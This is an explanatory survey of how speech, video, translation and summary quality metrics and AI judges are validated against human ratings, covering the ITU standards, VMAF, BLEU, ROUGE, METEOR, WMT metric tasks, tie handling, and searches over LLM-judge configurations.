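The ITU adopted PSQM, the Perceptual Speech Quality Measure, in 1996 as Recommendation P.861. It was meant to test codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. PSQM cuts the original and the received speech into frames of about 32 milliseconds, estimates how loud each frame sounds at each pitch, and adds up the differences between the two. KPN's entry in the first video trial used the same approach for pictures.

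PSQM compares each frame of the received speech with the frame at the same position in the original, which works if the delay between them never changes. The delay was constant in the codecs on which the ITU validated PSQM. In internet telephony, however, speech travels in packets that arrive at irregular intervals, and the receiver may change the delay during a call. If the delay grows by 40 milliseconds in a pause, listeners may not notice, but PSQM will compare every later frame with the wrong part of the original. None of the earlier recordings contained a changing delay, so high agreement with listeners on those recordings could not have revealed this problem.

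PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) replaced PSQM in 2001 as Recommendation P.862. It combined a newer version of KPN's model of hearing with British Telecom's alignment method, which estimates the delay separately for different parts of the recording. PESQ also allows for the mild filtering that telephone lines add. Because it removes the delay before scoring, a call with a one-second delay can get an excellent score even though the two people would keep interrupting each other. PESQ was built to predict the ratings of listeners who only heard recordings, so those ratings did not reflect this problem either.

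The ITU had designed PESQ for the narrow band of frequencies that traditional telephones carry, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Later networks carried a much wider range, and some of their software slightly slowed or sped up speech to hide late packets. An extension adapted PESQ to wider bands, but in 2011 the ITU standardised a new measure, POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), as Recommendation P.863. POLQA covers frequencies up to about 14,000 hertz and can assess speech that has been slowed or sped up. A 2018 edition extended it to the full range of hearing.

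Each replacement followed a change in the networks, and the older measures remained about as accurate as before on the material the ITU had validated them for. The same pattern appeared in the video trials on a smaller scale. CPqD's measure had a correlation of 0.79 over all clips in the first trial, but 0.85 without the worn analogue tapes, which were unlike anything in its training material. The TAPESTRIES measure, designed for one compression method at 50 Hz, came last in every test.

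### VMAF and measures trained on ratings

Netflix aimed more directly at agreement with viewers in VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which it published in 2016. VMAF uses support vector regression, a machine-learning method, to combine simpler measures into a score from 0 to 100. One measure estimates how much of the original video's visual information survives compression at each of four scales, another measures the loss of visible detail, and a third measures how much the picture changes from frame to frame.

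The researchers trained this combination on viewers' opinion scores, which amounts to choosing settings by agreement with human labels, except that the computer adjusts the settings continuously instead of trying a list of candidates. Combining simple measures makes sense because they fail in different situations. A measure of lost detail may work well for blur but badly for fast motion, where viewers notice less, and training can adjust when the combination relies on each measure. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, did not fit their image weights to opinion scores.

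Fresh test material is even more important when a measure has been trained on ratings. ITU (2022) gives guidance on using machine learning for such predictions, including how to design training and evaluation data and how to avoid overtraining, in which a measure is fitted to the peculiarities of its examples. The second VQEG trial gives mixed evidence about how serious overtraining is. Chiba University and CPqD both used data from the first trial to develop their entries. Chiba's had the lowest correlation in both tests, while CPqD's had the highest in the 625-line test. NASA's entry, which used no training, was among the leaders in the 625-line test but came fifth of six in the other.

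VMAF's scores also depend on the conditions in which people watched and rated its training videos. The standard version predicts the opinions of people watching a television from a fixed distance, and Netflix provides separate versions for phones and 4K screens. Sharpening a video or raising its contrast before compression can also increase the score. This became a problem when people began to use VMAF to compare encoders, because an encoder can score higher by altering the picture instead of preserving it. Netflix later added a mode that disregards such gains.

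## Comparisons of translation and summary metrics with human ratings

Speech and video measures compare a damaged signal with the original. A machine translation has no such original, so most early evaluators compared it with a reference, a human translation of the same text. This is a weaker standard, because two good translations of a sentence can share few words. Researchers call these evaluators metrics, and they tested how well the scores track quality by correlating them with people's ratings, as in the loudness and video trials.

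### Metrics that count shared words

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It counts how many of a translation's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, also occur in the reference. If pₙ is that share for runs of n words, then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in a reference translation, and penalizes translations shorter than the reference. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the cat sat on a mat" has shares of 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, so it scores only 0.54 despite a trivial difference. BLEU normally pools the counts over a whole test set, where such differences matter less. The IBM team that developed BLEU justified it by correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with two groups of human judges, but these covered only five sets of translations,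 two of them by human translators.

ROUGE, published in 2003, adapts BLEU to summaries. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE was designed around recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. If six words of an eight-word summary match a ten-word reference, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60.

ROUGE's designers also relied on correlation with human labels. But Graham (2015) points out in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* that those labels recorded how much of the reference's content an assessor found in the summary. That is a form of recall, so the labels may have favoured recall-based metrics.

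With METEOR, another translation metric, researchers chose the settings themselves by correlation. METEOR matches single words, combines precision P and recall R, and subtracts a penalty when the matched words are scattered:

METEOR = [PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)] · (1 − γ · F^β)

In the translation metric METEOR, F is the number of unbroken runs of matched words divided by the number of matched words. The first version, from 2005, had fixed values for the metric's three settings. In 2007 Alon Lavie and Abhaya Agarwal searched for the values that made METEOR's scores correlate best with human ratings of English translations.

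| Setting | What it controls | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Weight of recall | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| β | How the penalty grows with scattering | 3 | 0.83 |
| γ | Largest possible penalty | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The tuned version penalizes mild disorder more and extreme disorder less. If there are half as many runs as matched words, the penalty rises from 6% to 16%. If no two matched words are adjacent, it falls from 50% to 28%.

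### A comparison of 192 ROUGE variants

ROUGE users can choose among eight ways of counting matches, decide whether to reduce words to their stems and whether to drop common words such as "the", and report precision, recall or a combination of the two. They can score a whole system by the average or the median over its summaries. These choices give 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 configurations. Graham computed the correlation of each one with human ratings from a 2004 evaluation of news summaries, using the average of the content and linguistic quality scores as the human rating.

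| Configuration | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.797 |
| Best ROUGE: two-word runs, average precision, stems, common words dropped | 0.786 |
| Two-word runs, median recall, stems, common words kept | 0.672 |
| Four-word runs, otherwise the same | 0.641 |
| Single words, otherwise the same | 0.477 |
| Worst ROUGE: four-word runs, median recall, no stems, common words dropped | 0.293 |

Researchers had used the three configurations between the best and worst ROUGE variants to compare leading summarisation systems in 2014. An earlier study had recommended these configurations after testing only six variants. When Graham re-scored the systems with the best variant, the fourth-placed system moved to first and the second-placed system fell to seventh.

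In Graham's significance tests, 80 of the 192 variants were not significantly worse than any other, so the data don't identify a single best configuration. The tests take into account how closely two metrics' scores follow each other, so the size of a lead alone doesn't determine whether it is significant. BLEU's lead of 0.067 over one variant was significant, while its lead of 0.141 over another was not. Graham also picked the winner on the same summaries that supplied its correlation, so 0.786 is probably a little too high.

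The choice also depends on what the human label contains. When Graham used the content score alone, the winning variant's correlation rose to 0.878, but several other variants had significantly higher correlations, including a recall-based one at 0.912. Graham chose not to search for the best weighting of content and linguistic quality, because the search might find the weights that suited the metrics. Choosing labels by their agreement with the evaluators would make the comparison circular.

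### The yearly translation metrics task

Since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual comparison of metrics. Research groups and companies enter translation systems in a separate task, people rate a sample of the output, and the metrics score the same output. The comparison resembles a VQEG trial in that it uses new texts each year, although metric developers can train on the ratings from earlier years.

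The raters and their instructions have changed several times. At first the task's participants rated the translations, and from 2008 to 2016 they ranked them against each other. From 2017 raters scored each translation from 0 to 100. In 2020, researchers and translators scored English-to-German translations, while crowd workers scored Chinese-to-English translations by comparing each one with a reference.

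WMT has also changed how it ranks metrics. For whole systems, it first used Spearman's correlation, which heavily penalised a metric for ranking two systems of almost equal quality in the wrong order, and it switched to Pearson's in 2014. For single translations, it has used at least four versions of Kendall's τ that differ mainly in how they treat ties.

The same metric can agree well with human ratings one year and poorly another. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with ratings for English and German varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn suggest in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that the correlation was low before 2013 because some good systems were built on hand-written rules, and such systems tend to get low BLEU scores. The correlation improved as those systems became rarer.

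### Systems that inflate the correlation

Pearson's correlation can be high because of a single system. Suppose people and a metric score six translation systems as follows.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 40 |
| Metric score | 32 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 32 | 12 |

For systems A to E the correlation is 0, so the metric doesn't help choose between them. Adding F, an obviously bad system, raises the correlation to 0.99. Kendall's τ_b rises only from 0 to 0.36, because F is in just 5 of the 15 pairs and τ_b ignores how far F is from the others.

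Mathur and colleagues found the same effect in the 2019 results. They identified outlying systems from the human scores s alone:

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and removed any system with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 71.5 and the median distance from it is 1.5, so F has a z of −14 and no other system exceeds 1.2 in size. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier itself inflates it. Mathur and colleagues ignored the metric's scores when choosing which systems to remove because a system that the metric misjudges is evidence against the metric.

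The table shows some of the metrics' correlations with human ratings, with and without outliers. ESIM and YiSi-2 both use language models to compare meanings, but YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
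| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English to German, two bad systems out of 22 hid most of the difference between BLEU and ESIM and made YiSi-2 look useful, although it could not rank the other 20. Outliers can also lower a correlation. For Gujarati, most metrics overrated the outlying system, so leaving it out would hide a real mistake. It is therefore better to report the correlations both with and without outliers.

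The study also made a 2019 finding less alarming. WMT's organisers had found that correlations fell towards zero or below as they narrowed the comparison to the best few systems. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for every group of four adjacent systems in the ranking and found equally erratic results elsewhere. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. Four systems of similar quality are too few to show whether a metric fails on good translations.

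In a comparison of 1,362 pairs of systems, human raters confirmed an improvement of one or two BLEU points only about half of the time, although papers commonly reported improvements of that size. From 2021 to 2023, WMT used pairwise accuracy instead of Pearson's correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order, so an outlier system can affect only the pairs that include it.

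### Expert error annotation instead of crowd ratings

Changing who rates the translations can matter more than changing the formula. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators re-rated WMT's 2020 output for English to German and Chinese to English. They rated ten sets of translations per language pair, including three human translations for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Three translators from a pool of six annotated each segment (one or more sentences) and could see the whole document.

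The translators highlighted up to five errors per segment and labelled each with a type and a severity, rather than giving an overall mark, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A formula then turned the errors into a penalty, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. These weights are adjustable, so the human scores also depended on a choice of settings. Freitag and colleagues had tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chosen 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems.

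Experts ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The original ratings had placed one human translation into German last of ten, because its writer had deliberately paraphrased, and a human translation into English last of nine. For Chinese to English, the system that came second in the original ratings fell to ninth of ten in the expert ratings, and the two sets of ratings were negatively correlated across systems.

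Metrics agreed better with the experts, as these average correlations show.

| Language pair and level | With original ratings | With expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, systems (Pearson) | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Chinese to English, systems (Pearson) | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| English to German, single segments (Kendall) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Chinese to English, single segments (Kendall) | 0.16 | 0.30 |

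Almost all the metrics correlated with the expert ranking of systems more closely than the original human ratings did. Less random error in the labels would explain generally higher correlations, but it should not change the order of the metrics, which changed completely. Chance may be part of the reason, since there were only seven machine systems for German. Bias is the other likely reason, because the original raters seem to have preferred literal translations that were easy to check. Choosing a metric by its agreement with those raters would have meant selecting partly for that preference.

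The expert labels also showed that the metrics shared a weakness with no simple remedy. They failed to rank human translations first, as the experts clearly did. When Freitag and colleagues included human translations in the scoring, the average system-level Kendall correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese.

WMT's metrics task adopted expert annotation soon afterwards, but experts still disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is higher than under other rating methods. Experts also cost more, and Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 expert ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

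### Credit for ties

Counting errors creates many ties, because two translations without errors both get a penalty of zero. In WMT's 2022 English to German data, people gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same segment. None of the usual versions of Kendall's τ gives a metric credit for correctly scoring two translations as equal.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) uses six translations to show that two metrics can have almost the same τ_b even when one gets many more pairs wrong. The human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores the translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets the six pairs tied in the human scores wrong. Their τ_b values are 0.78 and 0.77.

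The proposed replacement is a pairwise accuracy that counts ties. If c pairs are in the same order in both sets of scores, g pairs are tied in both and there are N pairs in total, then

accuracy = (c + g) / N

This gives the two metrics 0.93 and 0.60. It also closes a loophole in how WMT averaged Kendall's τ, which is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score. WMT left such segments out of the average, so rounding a metric's scores until the difficult segments dropped out could raise its result.

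Accuracy alone would unfairly penalize metrics that almost never tie because they output long decimals. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold ε, and chooses the ε that gives the highest agreement with people. For example, suppose people find no errors in translations A and B and one minor error each in C and D, while a metric scores the four 0.90, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.79. People tie A with B and C with D.

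| Threshold ε | Pairs the metric ties | Correct pairs out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 |
| **0.01** | A–B | **5** |
| 0.04 | A–B, B–C | 4 |
| 0.05 | A–B, B–C, A–C | 3 |
| 0.06 | A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D | 4 |
| 0.11 | All | 2 |

Calibration would choose 0.01. A larger threshold would correctly tie C and D, but only after wrongly tying two other pairs.

The treatment of ties greatly affected the 2022 rankings. A version of GPT-4 prompted to grade translations scored 70% of the English–German pairs as ties. It ranked first of 18 by τ_b, sixth by calibrated accuracy, and fifteenth by an older version of τ that penalises ties. The highest calibrated accuracy was 0.605, but a dummy metric that called every pair a tie reached 0.534, so these accuracies mean little without that baseline.

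Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold ε on the same labels they use to rank the metrics. This probably causes little overfitting, since ε is one number fitted to more than 100,000 pairs and every metric gets the same advantage. But the result shows how well a metric does with an ideal threshold, and a user has to set the threshold beforehand. For one metric, using a threshold chosen on 2021 data changed the 2022 accuracy for English to German by only about 2%. The threshold did not transfer well for Chinese to English, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%.

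### The 2025 results and the 2026 task

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 evaluators and 16 language pairs. The human labels for two of the pairs came from MQM. Those for the other 14 came from a newer method, in which annotators highlight major and minor errors, as in MQM, but don't classify them by type, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100.

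For whole systems, WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human scores and another from the evaluator's scores, both for whether the first system is better. The evaluator's credit for the pair is

1 − |p_human − p_evaluator|

If the human scores give 0.50 (no evidence either way) and the evaluator's scores give 0.02, the credit is 0.52. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give 1 or 0 depending on a difference that could be due to chance alone. For single segments, WMT uses calibrated accuracy and compares only translations of the same text. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

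| Evaluator | How it works | Systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | **0.849** | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | **0.558** |
| chrF | Counts shared runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Counts shared runs of words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
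| COMET-22 | Model trained on earlier human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were best at ranking systems, while older formulas were best on single segments. Trained metrics had outperformed the formulas in the years just before. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed.

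Ties may explain some of the language models' poor results on single segments. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so its result of 0.193 is roughly the share of pairs that people tied, far below the 53% in 2022. Prompted models often give round numbers and so tie many pairs. Calibration can add ties but cannot break them, so these models lose credit for every pair they tie that people rated differently. GPT-4.1 even scored slightly below Sentinel-cand, which cannot detect whether a translation is faithful, so the single-segment figures are doubtful evidence that GPT-4.1 judges translations badly.

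The trained metrics were at a disadvantage because some translation systems had been tuned to score well on metrics like COMET. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. The older formulas depend on good references, and their system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones. GPT-4.1's was 0.03 lower.

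Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a difference in score has to be before people are likely to notice it. Two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points for there to be an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. A difference of 0.87 points was usually statistically significant in BLEU itself, so people may not be able to detect a significant gain in BLEU.

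The WMT (2026) task puts more emphasis on locating errors. Its main subtask is to mark major and minor errors in translations, and its planned baselines include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The scoring method matches each error the evaluator marks with one that people marked and measures the overlap in characters. If people highlight ten characters and the evaluator highlights eight, with six in common, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. Major errors count four times as much as minor ones.

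A second subtask still requires a score from 0 to 100. For entrants who only mark errors, the score is calculated automatically by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. According to WMT, the human annotators see three systems' translations at once and mark the errors before scoring. WMT also says that references are now corrected machine translations or automatically generated, instead of being written from scratch by translators. Metrics that count shared words could therefore favour output that resembles the machine translation behind the reference, whether or not that output is better.

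## Searches over the settings of AI judges

Each language model in the 2025 translation task graded with one prompt and one way of reporting a score, so the results depend on those settings as well as on the models. For example, GPT-4.1 might have given fewer translations the same score if its prompt had asked for finer scores. An AI judge has more settings than BLEU or a loudness meter, and many of them are choices of wording.

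| Setting | What the user chooses |
|---|---|
| Model | Which language model does the grading |
| Prompt | How much instruction to give, whether to include worked examples, whether to ask for an explanation |
| Output format | A letter for the better answer, a mark for each answer, a pass or fail on each criterion, and the range of any scale |
| Temperature | A number from 0 (least random) upwards |
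| Reasoning effort | How much working the model writes for itself before its verdict |
| Order | Whether to show a pair of answers in one order or in both and average the results |
| Number of runs | One verdict, or several combined by averaging or majority vote |

The order of the answers matters because many AI judges score the first answer higher. Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten and gives the first one an extra point. Two equally good answers then get 7 and 6 in one order and 6 and 7 in the other. Averaging over both orders gives each answer 6.5, so they tie as they should, but it requires twice as many judgements.

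### A search over 4,480 configurations

Published judges often differ in several settings at once. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, uses a different model, prompt, output format and set of requests from the older benchmark AlpacaEval, so comparing the two cannot show which change helped. Salinas and colleagues instead ran every combination of these choices:

- seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 32 and 72 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion)
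- four temperatures: 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1
- one answer order, or the average of both
- five output formats: the letter of the better answer, a five-step verdict from "A much better" to "B much better", a mark out of ten for each answer, a single preference between 0 and 1, or an average over five criteria such as clarity and conciseness
- four yes-or-no choices about the prompt: whether it includes a worked example, whether the judge must first answer the request itself, whether it must explain its verdict, and whether it must reply in JSON, a structured data format

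The formats and the yes-or-no choices give 5 × 2⁴ = 80 prompts. The models, temperatures and orders give 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 ways to run each prompt, for 4,480 configurations in all.

The human labels were votes from Chatbot Arena. Salinas and colleagues had a language model rate how well each user's request would test an assistant, and kept 6,548 of the 51,734 comparisons, those with specific, demanding requests. The less noisy of their two measures was item-level agreement, the share of comparisons in which the judge's verdict matched the human vote. There were three possible outcomes (A better, B better or a tie), so random guessing scores about 0.33.

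Running every configuration on every comparison would have wasted most of the effort on poor judges. The search therefore had three rounds:

1. Run all 4,480 configurations on 400 comparisons.
2. Run the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons.
3. Run the best 400 on all 3,548 comparisons set aside for the search.

The search ranked configurations on cost as well as agreement. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a judge with an agreement of 0.48 at 40 cents per thousand comparisons dominates one with 0.47 at 45 cents, but not one with 0.44 at 15 cents. The configurations that no other dominated ranked first. The search then set these aside, ranked the undominated configurations among the rest second, and so on. Cheap judges of moderate accuracy could therefore stay in the search alongside expensive ones.

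The three rounds needed about 4.7 million judgements, instead of 15.9 million for the full grid, and cost roughly $2,100. Salinas and colleagues estimate that testing as many judges by Arena-Hard's method, which grades 20 systems on all 500 requests, would cost $2.24 million. That difference is the thousandfold saving in their title, but making fewer judgements accounts for only about a tenfold saving. The rest comes from price, because they assume GPT-4 at $50 per thousand judgements for Arena-Hard, while the search ran open models on rented hardware for about 46 cents per thousand.

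To find out which settings mattered, Salinas and colleagues counted how often each one appeared among the 100 configurations with the highest agreement in the first round. They counted separately for models above and below 10 billion parameters.

| Setting | Effect on agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| Model | Largest effect; bigger was generally better, and Llama did better than Qwen or Gemma |
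| Output format | Almost as large; a mark out of ten for each answer worked best for small and large models |
| Both answer orders | Helped |
| Higher temperature | Hurt |
| Explaining, or answering the request first | Hurt |
| Worked example | Helped large models, confused small ones |
| JSON | Little effect |

The result for explanations is the most surprising, because asking a model to reason before it answers usually improves its work. However, none of the seven models had been trained to reason at length before answering, and Salinas and colleagues warn that reasoning models could change the findings. The counts measure how often a setting appears among the top configurations, not how many points of agreement it adds. They are still more reliable than the choice of a single best configuration, since luck on 400 comparisons can easily lift one configuration but is less likely to fill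 the top 100 with one output format.

Prompts that worked well for one model mostly worked well for others. Across the 80 prompts, correlations between the agreement scores of the three largest models ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. Correlations between those models and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones were only 0.65 to 0.72. A ranking of prompts from one large model should therefore mostly hold for another large model, but testing prompts on a small model to save money would be riskier.

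Salinas and colleagues then took the configuration with the highest agreement in each of three size classes and tested it on the 3,000 held-out comparisons. As baselines, they ran Arena-Hard's judge on GPT-4o mini and two models that other researchers had trained specifically to grade, PandaLM and JudgeLM.

| Judge | Agreement | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.33 | – |
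| PandaLM-7B | 0.38 | $6.00 |
| Picking the longer answer | 0.42 | – |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.42 | $8.60 |
| Tuned, small | 0.45 | $0.21 |
| Tuned, medium | 0.47 | $0.48 |
| Tuned, large | 0.49 | $0.48 |
| Arena-Hard's judge | 0.50 | $1.20 |

Each agreement figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so the large tuned judge roughly matched Arena-Hard's judge in agreement with humans, at 40% of the cost. The large tuned judge beat the rule of picking the longer answer by only seven points, and neither of the specially trained judges beat that rule.

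The table has no untuned version of the same models, so it does not show how much the search itself improved agreement. An untuned Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters had already reached 0.50 on 6,500 comparisons from the same collection. The search may have done more to avoid bad configurations than to find an exceptional one. That was still worthwhile, because agreement varied widely between configurations that used the same model.

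The large judge agreed best with Arena voters, but it was not clearly the best on two further tests. On PandaLM's test set, the medium judge agreed with people on 78% of items and the large one on 76%, compared with 67% for a 70-billion-parameter PandaLM. On system-level correlation over 20 models, the medium judge reached 0.93 (standard deviation 0.05) and the large one 0.86 (standard deviation 0.09).

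Selecting for agreement did not make order bias worse. Among the finalists, judges that agreed more with voters changed their verdict less often when the answers were swapped (r = −0.79). Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have favoured judges that reward length or style, which they did not test. This is a serious possibility because picking the longer answer was successful, so a judge could raise its agreement with these voters by giving more weight to length.

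### Eleven configurations for grading research reports

Most teams compare far fewer configurations. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Tencent picked a judge for a benchmark of 203 research tasks in Chinese and English. For each task, an AI agent searches the web and writes a report, and the judge marks the report pass or fail on each of about 20 criteria, such as whether it gives the right price in the right currency.

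For the selection, the team took one report for each of 20 tasks. Two or three experts independently judged each report on every criterion, for a total of 402 criteria. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.715. The experts then discussed the 65 criteria they had disagreed on and settled on one label for each. The team ran 11 configurations of four models three times each. Self-consistency in the table is the share of criteria on which all three runs gave the same verdict.

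| Model | Reasoning | Temperature | Accuracy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 0 | **84.25%** | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 84.00% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0 | 83.50% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 82.42% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 81.43% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | Default | 81.43% | 91.3% |
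| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Low | 0 | 80.10% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Default | 79.35% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 0 | 78.61% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 0 | 75.95% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 75.62% | **99.0%** |

The team chose the configuration in the top row. It leads the second row by only one criterion out of 402, so the labels are much stronger evidence for choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro than for choosing its reasoning effort or temperature. Low effort is still a sensible choice because it costs less and its verdicts repeat more often. The most self-consistent configuration was also the least accurate, which is another case of a judge repeating its mistakes.

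The 84.25% figure comes from the same labels used to choose the configuration, so it is probably slightly too high. A separate study gives some independent support. People ranked the reports of seven agents on 30 tasks, and the judge's scores put 19 of the 21 pairs of agents in the same order. But that study tested only the chosen configuration, so it cannot show whether a cheaper one would have ranked the agents equally well.

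### A prompt tuned on 540 labels

Rewriting a prompt until the judge's verdicts match the labels is also a search over settings, though people seldom count the versions they try. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a prompt this way and then checked it on held-out labels.

Researchers tested whether language models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict what the models have learned. They gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Some facts were true, some were made false by swapping names or dates, and some involved invented people and places. A judge rated how faithful each text was to its input, from 1 to 5.

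The researchers labelled 540 texts themselves and revised the prompt repeatedly, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, until its ratings came closer to theirs. They then ran the final prompt with five configurations on the same texts and 108 new ones. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa with the human labels.

| Judge | Tuning labels (540) | Held-out labels (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
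| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell by 0.2 on the new texts, while the other judges' agreement fell only slightly or rose. If the new texts had simply been harder, all the judges should have done worse. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which makes sense because only DeepSeek's ratings guided the revisions. With only 108 texts, though, the size of the fall is uncertain.

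DeepSeek was also the worst judge on the labels used to tune its prompt. Four configurations not used in the tuning did better with the same prompt, so changing the model helped more than rewriting the instructions had. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people, but using it to rate more than 100,000 texts would have cost too much, so the team chose Kimi K3.

The choice of judge changed the study's result. Kimi rated texts based on false facts 0.049 points lower than matching texts based on true ones. DeepSeek put the difference at 0.177 points, which would have looked like good evidence that models resist false input. But on the labelled texts, Kimi's ratings exceeded people's by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by only 0.16 when they were false. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the effect Kimi measured, so even the better judge's ratings cannot establish whether the effect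 is real. Comparing a judge's errors under each condition of the experiment reveals this kind of bias, which its overall kappa does not show.

### Grader choices that developers have documented

Published selections like these are uncommon. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of research on generated text in which fewer than 8% of studies that used an AI judge explicitly checked it against human judgement. Studies that compared several judges in this way before choosing one must be even rarer.

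*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with doctor-written grading criteria, to Japanese medicine. Two doctors independently judged whether a model's response met each criterion, and a group that included doctors settled their disagreements. The team compared nine judge configurations against the resulting 997 labels. The table gives the average gap between the judge's and the doctors' scores for a whole conversation, along with balanced F1, which combines precision and recall.

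| Grader | Average gap in score | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | **0.144** | **0.851** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.187 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.197 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.184 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.180 | 0.825 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.226 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 0.189 | 0.820 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low reasoning | 0.216 | 0.820 |
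| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.261 | 0.795 |
| Two doctors with each other | 0.235 | 0.756 |

The team chose Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off. Its F1 (95% interval 0.826 to 0.874) is practically tied with those of the next three graders, but it has a clearer lead in the accuracy of whole scores. It also runs on the team's own hardware, so its developer can't change or withdraw it, as the developer of a commercial model could. All nine graders beat the agreement between two doctors, but that is a low bar for graders measured against settled labels.

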